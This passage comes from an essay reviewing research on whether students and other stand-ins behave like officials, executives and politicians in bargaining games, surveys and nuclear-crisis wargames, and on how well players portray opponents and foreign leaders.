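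LeVeck and colleagues attribute the higher demands to experience. Among the elites, people with more years in their field demanded more and offered more. They were also older, so the elite sample alone could not separate the effects of age and experience. In a comparison sample of 1,007 people from an online labour market, whose ages varied widely but who had no special experience of policy, older people did not demand noticeably more. This makes age a less likely explanation. The evidence still doesn't show whether negotiators learned to insist on a fair share through experience or whether people who already did so were more likely to stay in the profession.

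The difference may also come partly from what each group believed about its opponents. The elites knew they were playing other elites, and the students knew they were playing students. Someone who expects a generous offer can make a high demand with little risk. The experiment does not show how a former trade official would treat a student, or the reverse.

Politicians care who they are playing against. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2023) had 1,109 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play the ultimatum game. They randomly varied whether the other player was a citizen or a fellow politician, and whether that person belonged to or supported the politician's own party. The stakes were an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs, because paying politicians to take part might have been illegal.

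| Other player | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen, same party | 64% | 17% |
| Citizen, rival party | 53% | 28% |
| Politician, same party | 51% | 29% |
| Politician, rival party | 45% | 34% |

The average offer varied by 19 points depending on who would receive it, far more than the four-point gap between LeVeck's elites and students. Whether players see their counterparts as supporters, colleagues or rivals could therefore matter more in a game than whether the players have ever held office. Students who know one another from class may be bargaining as friends, whatever roles they have been assigned.

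Across all conditions the politicians offered 54%, compared with averages of 40% to 43% in studies of other people in industrialised countries. Experienced people offered more in both studies. LeVeck's elites also demanded more than students, but the politicians' demands, at about 26%, were in line with everyone else's. Neither study supports the view that hard-headed negotiators offer little and accept whatever they are offered.

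There are some reasons to doubt the politicians' generosity. Sheffer and colleagues did not ask citizens the same questions, so the comparison is with other researchers' results. The money the politicians gave to a supporter was imaginary, though earlier work suggests that real stakes change little in this game. More than half of the politicians came from an online survey of American local and state officials, in which fewer than 4% of those invited took part. But the pattern held in countries with much higher response rates, including Belgium, where 85% of the Walloon parliament played.

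### Trust between executives

In the best-known comparison of chief executives and students, the economists Ernst Fehr and John List had both groups play a version of the trust game (*The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, 2004). The executives came from the Costa Rican coffee industry. In the game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters increase the amount, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Both players can end up better off, but only if the sender risks the recipient keeping everything.

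The executives sent and returned more than the students did, so they captured more of the available gains from trust. In some rounds the sender could also threaten a penalty if the recipient returned too little. The threat backfired in both groups, and recipients returned the most when the sender could have threatened them but chose not to. An experiment with only students would therefore have understated how much executives trust one another, but would have correctly shown that threats backfire.

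Executives may trust more than students because running a company makes people trusting, because trusting people rise to run companies, or because students trust unusually little. Michèle Belot, Raymond Duch and Luis Miller examined the last possibility in their 2015 paper *A Comprehensive Comparison of Students and Non-Students in Classic Experimental Games*, which compared students with ordinary adults rather than executives. The students behaved more selfishly in games about sharing, trusting and contributing to a common fund, and differences in demographics, intelligence and attitude to risk did not explain this. The two groups differed little in games that depended on working out what others would do, such as the guessing game.

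Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv found a compatible result in *Testing the Waters*, a 2021 article that compared students with a representative sample of Americans and with online workers. Students were towards one end of the range on many measures, but the relationships between different behaviours were similar across the groups, and students answered less erratically than the others. A researcher could therefore have learned from students which behaviours go together, but often not the levels of those behaviours in the wider population.

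These baselines change the meaning of a gap between students and elites. If students give away less than nearly everyone, executives who give more may just be behaving like other adults. A student playing a chief executive is too selfish either way, but the cause affects who could replace the student. If the problem is the use of students rather than the lack of executives, a retired teacher or a shop manager would be an improvement, and much easier to recruit than an executive.

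### Familiar tasks and working habits

Professionals might do better than students only when a task resembles their work. *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, a 1999 paper by David Cooper, John Kagel and colleagues, tested this in an experiment with Chinese students and managers. Under central planning, a factory that produces a lot one year gets a higher target the next, so an efficient manager has a reason to hold back and pass for an inefficient one. The experiment turned this problem, which the managers knew from their jobs, into a game between firms and planners.

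Despite their experience of the economy, the managers had to learn the strategic move over repeated rounds, as the students did. The two groups differed in how much the wording of the game affected them. Some sessions described the game in the language of factories and planners, others in neutral terms, and the realistic language helped the managers more than the students. This suggests that expertise depends partly on recognising a situation, and that an abstract game can give professionals little to recognise. The result supports using realistic scenarios when the players are officials, though the realism may help less with students.

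In the Dutch study, by contrast, familiarity seems to have made the politicians worse. Vis and Stolwijk asked people to set a budget for dealing with nuisance residents. Some read that there were 23 such residents and others read that there were 53. Students budgeted more for the larger number, but the politicians did not, even though both groups agreed afterwards that the budgets should differ. The task should have favoured the politicians, because setting local budgets is close to a councillor's daily work.

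Vis and Stolwijk suggest that routine is the reason. A councillor can answer quickly from habit, while a student who has never set a budget has to stop and think. The politicians also thought nuisance more important than the students did, however many people were involved. A councillor may have heard from angry residents often enough to want a serious response when 23 people are involved. That would be a sensible judgment about local politics, but it would look like an error in an experiment that only measures whether the budget rises with the number of people.

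In the same study, the researchers also asked how likely it was that a town would make the front pages, in some versions because of a terrorist attack. Students rated headlines from terrorism as more likely than politicians did, but this could easily be due to a difference in the task rather than between the people. Politicians answered about their own municipality, while students answered about Apeldoorn, where there had been an attack about a decade before.

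Working habits may also explain the bargaining results. In the ultimatum game the players meet once, anonymously, so refusing an offer can't build a reputation. Diplomats face the same counterparts year after year, and a delegation that accepts a bad deal can expect another. Refusing low offers therefore makes sense in diplomacy, and a negotiator might carry the habit into a game where it brings no benefit. LeVeck and colleagues see the same behaviour in climate talks, where poorer countries have been prepared to reject agreements they consider unfair. If habit does explain the elites' refusals, a researcher interested in diplomacy would want to observe this "mistake", and students who maximised their winnings would be less realistic stand-ins for diplomats.

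Professional experience can bring people's behaviour closer to textbook predictions. LeVeck and colleagues cite studies in which professional tennis players, footballers and traders behaved more like self-interested calculators than less experienced people did. In those fields, results come quickly and predictable players lose. A foreign minister may wait years to find out whether a decision was right, and may never find out what the alternative would have brought.

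Levitt and List (2006), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?*, treat people's choices as dependent on money, context, who is watching and how they came to take part. On that view, recruiting real officials solves only part of the problem, because an official who faces an unfamiliar task in front of a researcher may apply the wrong habits or have no relevant ones.

### Does experience change how people decide?

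Dietrich and colleagues argue for elite samples because elites "behave fundamentally differently from non-elites". They rely largely on the 2013 review by Hafner-Burton and co-authors. They take from it the claims that experienced leaders choose better rules of thumb for their circumstances, signal more credibly and are less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

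The review gives weaker support than that. By Vis and Stolwijk's count, it surveyed 18 traits that could influence political decisions and found evidence that experienced and inexperienced people differ in six. Later experiments have produced mixed results on some of its main claims. Results from the guessing game support the idea that elites reason more strategically. The Dutch politicians reacted less than students to talk of losses, which is consistent with the review, but legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel reacted about as strongly as citizens. Elites waited for more money in LeVeck's experiment, but legislators wanted about the same premium as the public to delay a community centre.

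The bargaining result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that experience makes people more rational in the economist's sense. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor themselves helped run the experiment, which found that experienced people moved further from pure self-interest. This does not refute the broader claim that experience matters, but it means that knowing a player is experienced is not enough to predict the direction in which they will differ from a student.

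Sceptics point to the similarities between professionals and students. Guillaume Fréchette's 2015 review of laboratory experiments with both groups found that most would have led to the same conclusion with either one, and that professionals were not reliably closer to what theory predicts. Kertzer's collection of experiments on political elites also shows a low overall rate of differences. The Monkey Cage's *In Defense of Studying College Students* (2011) goes further, relaying the argument that student subjects are not an inherent problem and that critics must show that they are in a given case.

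That is a reasonable rule for a theory about people in general. It is less so when a researcher has students play a cabinet and reports how often they chose war, because Mintz's study of officers showed that such a figure can be far off. The sceptics' evidence also mostly concerns what a researcher would conclude about a theory. Two groups can both contradict the theory of self-interest, as LeVeck's elites and students did, and still differ in how much they offer.

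The remaining differences often persist after researchers adjust for the composition of the groups. In the three-country study, accounting for age and sex did little to change the gaps between legislators and citizens. In the Dutch study, adjusting for education, sex, mathematical skill and political outlook did not generally remove the differences between politicians and students. But researchers cannot fully adjust for age when comparing politicians with students, because almost no students are 55 and very few councillors are 20. They also seldom measure the ambition or taste for conflict that might lead someone into politics.

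There is little evidence that experience itself causes the differences. Vis and Stolwijk found no significant difference between the responses of councillors who had served longer, or who spoke for their party on public order, and those of their colleagues. But many of the politicians had not answered the question about their service, so the test was weak. LeVeck found stronger evidence, linking years of experience to higher demands, but that study also compared different people at one point in time. To learn whether holding office changes how people make decisions, researchers would have to test the same people before they take office and again some years later.

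### Students in the chief executive's chair

Games about business and technology often need someone to play the head of a company. The evidence on bargaining and trust suggests that a student in that role will offer less, trust less and give back less than a real executive would. The effect can be larger for a whole game than for one player, because cooperation usually depends on every player. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of executives but only 45% of students would honour an informal agreement. If three companies decide independently, the agreement survives in about 22% of games with executives and 9% of games with students, a drop of more than half.

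There are reasons not to apply such a correction mechanically. Fehr and List's executives came from one industry in a small country, where executives may well expect to deal with one another again. They also played for their own benefit and did not answer to shareholders. The head of a listed company may have to explain to a board any loss that comes from trusting a competitor, and so might show less trust at work than in the experiment. It's even possible that selfish students sometimes act, by accident, as real executives do under that pressure.

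How students react to a change in conditions is probably a better guide to executives' behavior than how much students cooperate in the first place. In Fehr and List's experiment, recipients returned less when threatened with a penalty, whether they were executives or students. A game with student players might therefore give a fair idea of whether threats between companies would help or harm cooperation, but understate how common cooperation would be among executives.

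## Does the background of the players change the course of a wargame?

Most of the comparisons so far gave one person one choice. Wargame players usually decide in teams, over several moves, against opponents who react, so a small difference between officials and stand-ins could grow or disappear by the end of a game. Suppose, with invented figures, that two sides make five moves each, and that students have a 10% chance of escalating at each move while officials have a 20% chance. Nobody would escalate in about 35% of games between students, compared with 11% of games between officials. The 10-point gap at each move becomes a 24-point gap between games, partly because both sides come from the same pool. Team discussion could instead narrow the gap if cautious members restrain rash ones.

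Reddie (2024), who designs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that they capture this interaction and surveys do not, but lists "elite" versus "non-elite" play among the field's open questions. Players also seem to take in more of the scenario than survey respondents do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared an online version of its wargame with a survey that used the same material. In the wargame, 97.5% of participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% in the survey.

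### A nuclear crisis with 580 players

Schneider and colleagues' 580 players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71% were American and 73% were men. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 18% were students or beginners. Roughly one in six claimed expertise in nuclear matters, and about as many in cyber operations. They played at military colleges, universities and a nuclear laboratory in the United States, at events in Argentina, Norway and Thailand, and online.

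The researchers randomly divided the players into 115 teams of four to six, and each team chose its own head of state, defence minister and other cabinet members. The team governed a fictional nuclear power whose neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second scenario the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Some teams, chosen at random, had a cyber exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and block a launch. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Each team discussed each scenario and wrote one response plan for it, but no live opponent reacted to the plan.

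In the first scenario, a third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert and none used them. After the invasion, 81% went on alert, and nine of the 97 teams that played this scenario used nuclear weapons. All nine had the exploit. About half of the teams had one, so if it had made no difference, this would have happened by chance only about once in 500 times. Teams that knew the neighbour could hack them mostly became more careful, though some handed launch authority to junior commanders or machines. Schneider and colleagues attribute the exploit's effect to overconfidence. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway.

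Expertise made little visible difference to what teams did after the invasion.

| Teams | Number | Nuclear alert | Nuclear use | Cyber attack on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a nuclear expert | 48 | 81% | 6 teams | 58% |
| Without a nuclear expert | 49 | 82% | 3 teams | 65% |
| With a cyber expert | 48 | 79% | 5 teams | 60% |
| Without a cyber expert | 49 | 84% | 4 teams | 63% |
| Average age under 30 | 13 | 77% | 1 team | 69% |
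| Average age 50 or over | 15 | 87% | 1 team | 60% |

The rows for teams without an expert show the total minus the teams with an expert. For cyber attacks, these rows are based on an assumed total of 60, which is the sum in the breakdowns by place, age and sex, rather than the published total of 67.

Teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons six times and the other teams three times, a difference well within the range of chance. About 93 nuclear experts played in 60 teams, so a typical "expert" team had only one or two among its five or so members. The session at Sandia National Laboratories is a better test, because its players were technical nuclear experts or people starting careers in nuclear policy. One of the 11 teams there used nuclear weapons, or 9%, the same rate as in the whole series.

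Seniority may have mattered early in the crisis. In the first scenario, two of the 13 teams with an average age under 30 went on alert, compared with 11 of the 23 teams with an average age of 50 or over. The trend across age groups falls just short of statistical significance and had mostly disappeared by the second scenario.

The players in Argentina and Norway were mainly naval officers, and they too were more likely to raise the alert. Nine of their 17 teams (53%) did so in the first scenario, compared with 30% of teams elsewhere. In the second, all 17 did, compared with 78% elsewhere. This fits the preference for "doing something" that Mintz and colleagues found among officers. But 12 of the 17 teams happened to have the exploit, compared with fewer than half of the teams elsewhere, and having the exploit made alerts more common. The figures also don't show whether the difference was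 due to the officers' profession or their nationality. Schneider and colleagues did notice one national difference in reasoning: American players struggled to see why a country would fight over a border region unless it contained something valuable, such as a port.

All of these comparisons concern levels, so they do not show whether the exploit emboldened experts as much as everyone else. The series is too small to answer that, because dividing the 97 teams by the four cyber conditions and by whether they included an expert leaves about 12 teams in each group. Schneider and colleagues leave the effects of expertise and culture to future research.

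### Playing alone against live opponents

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes SIGNAL, an experimental wargame from Sandia, Berkeley and other American laboratories that gives players live opponents but no teammates. Three people each run a fictional country for five rounds and score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their home territory. In each round they negotiate, place tokens to signal where they might act, and then take turns to build or attack. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons, which cost about as much to use as other weapons. The designers added no further penalty because they wanted any norm against nuclear use to come from the players. They recruited national security staff, military personnel, students and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and also opened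 the game to the public.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 online games with 1,275 players. In about half of the games, the nuclear powers had only large nuclear weapons. In the rest, they also had "tailored" ones, such as precise low-yield warheads, which some strategists fear would make nuclear war more likely by making it seem tolerable. The estimates imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games, whether or not the tailored weapons were available.

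Among the 850 players with nuclear weapons, about 36% were the first in their game to use one. Players who had worked in national security were about as likely to do so as the rest: their odds were 6% higher, with a margin of error from about 30% lower to 60% higher. Players who reported some knowledge of nuclear issues were less likely to strike first, though this difference was significant only by a lenient standard. Women were also less likely than men to strike first. The figures for which players used nuclear weapons at any point add little, because they match the results for whole games exactly and so seem to record whether anyone in the game used them.

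Reddie and Goldblum describe the differences between games with more and fewer expert players as negligible. Most of the estimates are small, but they are too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference. In one exception, each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%.

The design may have hidden some effects of background. In early tests, Letchford and colleagues found that even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played, so they drew a map unlike any real region. This kept players' opinions of Russia or China from affecting their play, but it also made much of an official's knowledge useless. Some players also ignored the goals of the game and tried to arrange a three-way tie, provoked other players for fun or fired nuclear weapons at random, so the 73% is a poor guide to how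 often leaders would use them.

Reddie and Goldblum also put similar dilemmas to 208 people in a survey, where tailored weapons made a large difference. About a third of respondents who had only large nuclear weapons recommended using one, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who also had tailored weapons. The odds of recommending nuclear use were about a third as high for respondents aged 30 or over as for younger ones, and nearly twice as high for moderates and conservatives as for liberals. In the wargame, neither age nor politics clearly affected whether anyone used nuclear weapons. A researcher who relied on the survey would have expected players' ages and politics to strongly affect the outcome of a game.

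Part of this contrast comes from how the survey counted answers, since respondents could recommend as many measures as they liked. If only the top recommendation counts, nuclear use falls to about 9% without tailored weapons and 15% with them, and the difference is no longer significant.

Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, defend the use of non-experts. They treat whether experts play differently as an empirical question, and argue that such games are meant to detect changes in behaviour when conditions change, not to predict behaviour. For the results to apply to leaders, however, leaders would still have to respond to the change as the players did. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, because the effect of tailored weapons depended heavily on the format even though no leaders took part in either version.

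### Senior officials and the nuclear threshold

Senior officials who played wargames during the Cold War were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of games in which American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The players held back partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

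The American public looks more willing to use nuclear weapons. For their 2013 article *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans about a hypothetical attack on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Fewer than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. However, as the Belfer Center wrote in its announcement of a talk by Pauly (*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*), "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons".

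Officials showed more restraint than citizens, but this may be partly because the two groups were studied under different conditions. The officials discussed a crisis with colleagues, often one involving a nuclear-armed enemy, while the survey respondents answered alone about terrorists who did not yet have a nuclear weapon. Fear of retaliation was one of the officials' main reasons for holding back, so the choice of scenario could explain much of the gap.

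The newer wargames also suggest that restraint does not require senior players. Schneider's mixed pool of players, which included students, rarely used nuclear weapons, even against an invader that was considering a nuclear strike. But players in SIGNAL were not always restrained. The most likely explanation for the difference is what players thought was at stake. In SIGNAL, a large nuclear weapon removes six hexagons from a map, whereas one of Schneider's players wanted to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths".

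Format and scenario could therefore account for most of the gap between Pauly's officials and the public, and nobody knows how much comes from differences between the two groups themselves. To find out, researchers would have to give officials and citizens both the same game and the same survey. Schwartz and Horowitz came fairly close to the shared survey when they polled British MPs and the public, but they asked how to respond to nuclear threats, not whether to launch a strike.

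The officials' restraint has some support in history. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title has been an almost unqualified no. But game designers often write situations more desperate than any that leaders have faced since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice, and highlights the political difficulties of crossing the threshold. If a scenario leaves out these difficulties, even a retired president might play it too aggressively.

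Replacing one group of senior players with another may matter less. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, covers games at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players used cyber operations in remarkably consistent ways, even though the adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players themselves varied. This suggests that the results didn't depend on which experts played, though students might have played differently.

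### Personality and the make-up of teams

A player's temperament can matter as much as rank. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence from wargames that players start wars more out of overconfidence than out of fear. If leaders are more prone to overconfidence than the people who stand in for them, as the review by Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggests, games with stand-ins may make war look less likely than it is.

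One remedy is to choose stand-ins who resemble the leaders in temperament. Hermann and Hermann tried this in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967), matching players to the leaders of 1914 by personality. Stand-ins are plentiful, and researchers can test them before assigning roles. But researchers have to infer a dead statesman's personality from documents, and a player with the Kaiser's temperament still lacks his army, court and upbringing.

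It is also hard to tell whether such casting has worked, because each historical crisis happened only once. If the leaders of 1914 had a 70% chance of going to war, a perfect cast would still keep the peace in about three games out of ten. A stronger test would be to compare many games of the same crisis played by matched players with many played by people cast at random.

Playing in a team may not correct the biases of its members. In three large experiments, Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne found that groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader. The experiments tested biases that push foreign policy in a hawkish direction, such as the tendency to take bigger risks when facing a loss. Diverse groups showed about as much bias as uniform ones, with perhaps slightly more dissent. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin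 made the call?* (2022), Wayne said the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

This supports applying experiments on individuals to cabinets, at least for these biases. It also suggests that the effect of tailored weapons was missing in SIGNAL more because of the rules, opponents and repeated moves than because of any general difference between surveys and group decisions, since SIGNAL players had no teammates. However, recruiting players of different backgrounds for a team may not remove a bias that they all share.

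Teams of stand-ins may treat their leader differently than real cabinets do. One of Schneider's players reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". An American president can order a nuclear strike without the cabinet's consent, so these teammates had a power over their leader that real advisers lack. They also had no careers to lose. If players restrain one another more easily than advisers restrain a president, rash leaders will get their way less often in the game than in reality.

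It also matters which member of a team has the experience. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders compares the two Presidents Bush, who both went to war with Iraq and shared several advisers, though the father had far more foreign-policy experience than the son. An experienced president is better able to question what advisers propose, and experienced advisers can't fully make up for a president who lacks that ability. By the same logic, a retired general who plays defence minister to a student president may have less effect on the game than one who plays the president. The published results of the 580-player game show which teams included an expert, but not whether the expert was in charge.

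### When nobody has experience

Expert players are hardest to find for the situations that wargames are most useful for exploring. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) argued that the newer a military concept is, the fewer people understand it, and that those who don't often fail to realise this. He drew on research in which people in the bottom quarter for skill tended to place themselves in the second-highest quarter. In one game, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts. A game like that shows how novices would struggle with a new idea, but little about what skilled people could do with it.

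Downes-Martin also cites research that people cannot reliably predict how they would have decided with different information. A general has no more experience of nuclear war than a student, so the general's choice in a game is partly a guess about what he or she would do in a real one. Downes-Martin also warned that senior players try to win approval from their boss or their branch of the armed forces, for instance by making sure that nobody sinks the aircraft carriers.

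Specialist knowledge didn't protect players from overconfidence in Schneider's game. Teams with a cyber expert attacked the neighbour's nuclear command about as often as other teams did, though an expert might have been expected to distrust the exploit. It was deliberately extreme, and Schneider and colleagues think such a weapon is unlikely unless a country has built a highly centralised command system with few backups.

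Whether inexperienced players are a problem depends on what the game is for. Real leaders would also be novices in a nuclear crisis. In *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (2022), Anderson, a former senior Pentagon official, urged senior American leaders, especially civilians, to learn more about the demands of such a crisis. A team of nuclear strategists may be too competent to represent these leaders in a game meant to predict how they would cope, but is the better choice if the aim is to find the best response. Games about AI systems that nobody has yet built raise the same problem.

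Seniority can still help in a new kind of crisis when parts of it are familiar. A former minister who has never faced a nuclear threat may know how slowly orders travel through a department, which allies will object and what parliament will tolerate, while a student would have to learn all this from the briefing.

Downes-Martin recommended testing players' knowledge before the game, limiting the number of new concepts, and playing repeatedly with the same people so that they gain some experience. Repetition helps when the aim is to find good strategies, but it makes the players less like a leader who will face the crisis only once. He also advised organisers to study how players interpret information and why they reject options, and to put less weight on their decisions. This is useful for any kind of stand-in, because a player's reasons can show whether a choice rested on something a real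 official would know to be false.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues base their case for using wargames in research partly on how closely elite players resemble real decision-makers. So expert players matter most when a researcher wants to know what leaders would do. They also matter when the answer depends on practical knowledge, such as how a navy would enforce a blockade or how long a government could keep an alert secret.

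## Can players act as someone unlike themselves?

Organisers who can't recruit officials usually write a role brief, which tells each player whom to portray, what that person wants and sometimes how they think. If players could follow a brief faithfully, it would matter much less who they were. A pacifist could play a hawkish defence minister and order the strikes that the minister would order. But players may fall back on their own views or on a stereotype of defence ministers.

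Using one's own views as a guide to someone else's is called projection. Drawing on work by the psychologist Ames, Kertzer and colleagues express the mixture of projection and stereotype in an equation. Leaving out random error, it is:

estimate of another's view = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype

D runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the other person seems more similar. An American student would therefore mostly project their own views onto an American official who seemed like-minded, but rely mostly on a stereotype to guess the views of a Russian general. The equation describes beliefs about other people, not behaviour in games, but it suggests when the choice of player pool matters most. A different pool will give different results if D is high, but if D is low, pools that share a stereotype will give similar results, which may all be wrong.

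### Answering as a political opponent

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, tested how well people can answer for someone else. They gave 2,212 Americans a questionnaire about moral values, which some versions asked them to answer as themselves and others as a typical liberal or a typical conservative. The imitations correctly showed liberals caring more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and less about group loyalty, authority and purity, but they exaggerated the differences. The imitated liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 1.41 points on a six-point scale, while the real ones differed by 0.57. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative differed by only 0.98.

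The size of the exaggeration depended on who was imitating. The table covers the half of the questionnaire on how relevant each concern is to judging right and wrong.

| Concern | Real gap | Gap imagined by liberals | By moderates | By conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.57 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Group loyalty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
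| Purity | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

Liberals were the least accurate overall, mainly because they greatly underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. They also exaggerated how much typical liberals care about these values. Conservatives caricatured their own side too, so casting players in roles that match their politics would not remove the problem. The participants were volunteers on a research website, and conservatives who visit such a site may know more liberals than most conservatives do. The ranking of the groups is therefore less certain than the finding of general exaggeration, which also held in a comparison with a nationally representative sample.

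If players exaggerate in the same way, a game that compares a liberal president with a conservative one will probably show a difference that is in the right direction but far too large.

In a 1972 experiment, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical "hawk" or "dove" on campus would endorse (summarized by the psychologist Clark McCauley, quoted in Econlib, 2013). Other hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by doves. So the doves exaggerated the hawks' views, while the hawks barely exaggerated the doves'. A dovish player cast as a hawkish general might make the general too extreme.

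People don't always err towards the extreme, however. Mike Yeomans, in *The straw man effect* (2022), had supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law describe the most common arguments on both sides, with a reward for good imitations. Their imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments. The more politically sophisticated participants described their own side better but not their opponents'. These results may differ from the earlier ones because participants wrote out arguments rather than marking a scale or summing up a typical hawk. Either way, researchers cannot simply scale answers down on the assumption that players overact.

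### Passing as the other side

Other researchers have tested whether people can pass as their opponents, which the economist Bryan Caplan called the "ideological Turing test". For Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 American partisans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans. About half of them were pretending, and they could earn a bonus by being convincing. Another 746 partisans, paid for correct guesses, could not tell the real statements from the fake ones, even when the statements claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans were as convincing as weak ones. One statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones.

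In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) had 600 people write reasons for and against their own position on Covid vaccines, Brexit or veganism. Another 1,200 rated how much they agreed with those reasons. An imitation passed if people who really held the view agreed with it about as much as with the average genuine argument. About 54% passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Writers who often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents did no better.

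These pass rates probably overstate how well the writers imitated the other side. Many of the imitations contained sarcasm and insults, which the researchers removed before the rating. One vaccine supporter had described opponents as "idiots" who expected to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of the belief. In a game, nobody removes a player's contempt for the character. The standard was also low for vegans posing as non-vegans, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about genuine arguments for their own side. Only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed a stricter standard that required clear agreement.

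Players can each pass as an opponent and still give a misleading picture of opponents as a group. Suppose half of real ministers would order a strike in a crisis, but 90% of the players portraying them do. No single player would seem fake, because many real ministers would also strike, but a researcher using the game to estimate how often ministers strike would greatly overestimate it. Partisans can also fill 100 words with familiar slogans, whereas a player deciding whether to blockade a port has no stock answer to repeat.

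Playing a role can also change a player's own outlook. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own or the opposite side of a divisive issue. Those who argued the opposite side changed their own views and became less hostile to people who disagreed with them on the issue. This doesn't show that they portrayed the other side accurately.

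### Officials misjudge people too

Real officials also have to predict how other people will react, and they can be poor at it. Kertzer and colleagues surveyed American foreign-policy elites, who thought the public was more isolationist than it was on nearly every subject. Their average estimate was close on only one of 24 questions, the one about using force to protect the oil supply.

Elites underestimated public support for engagement abroad whether they supported or opposed it themselves. Projection can't explain this pattern, because supporters who assumed the public shared their views would have overestimated public support. In domestic politics, by contrast, earlier studies found that politicians tend to assume voters agree with them.

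The elites also misjudged how the public responds to news. In the experiment about sending troops to repel an invasion, NATO's endorsement raised public support by 19 points, but the elites' estimates of that support rose by only 4. They underestimated public support by 28 points when NATO opposed the mission and by 43 when NATO endorsed it. Government experience did not consistently improve the estimates, and the most educated elites were the furthest off.

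An official may therefore be the best person to play an official, but not necessarily to play voters, an ally or an enemy. If a game includes a public that reacts to the players' moves, a panel of former ministers playing that public might make it too hostile to foreign commitments and too indifferent to allied support.

### Portraying foreign leaders

Foreign leaders are the hardest roles to fill with real decision-makers, so a country's own citizens usually play the enemy in its wargames. Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played both the American and the Japanese sides. *Being “Red”*, by Rosenberg, a professor at the college and a naval reservist, describes the assumption that the Japanese would use tactics similar to the Americans' own. Rosenberg thinks this inattention to Japanese methods contributed to the tactical surprises the US Navy suffered from Pearl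 Harbor to Guadalcanal.

The games were still useful because they cast doubt on the belief that the United States would easily win a Pacific war, and they helped prepare the future high command for the strategy and enormous supply demands of such a war. Distance and fuel constrain an admiral of any nationality, so American players could discover those problems without thinking like Japanese officers, but they were less likely to discover how the Japanese preferred to fight.

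By the 1970s the college knew that the Soviet approach to naval war differed fundamentally from the American one. In 1976 a resident team of intelligence specialists began playing or advising the Soviet side, which students or visiting admirals had played before. Until then, officers often cared more about beating a colleague than about portraying the enemy. Rosenberg credits the specialists with making the opponent more realistic and credible, though he does not compare outcomes of games with and without them.

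According to Rosenberg, even the specialists could make only "educated guesses" about Soviet choices. To avoid revealing secret sources, they sometimes had to portray the Soviets less accurately than they could have. American officers who returned for several games also learned to predict the specialists' team rather than the Soviets. In the scenarios, the United States never started the war, so the designers often had the Soviet Union start it without adequately explaining why. Such a game could test how American officers would respond to Soviet tactics, but it could not show whether Soviet leaders would choose war.

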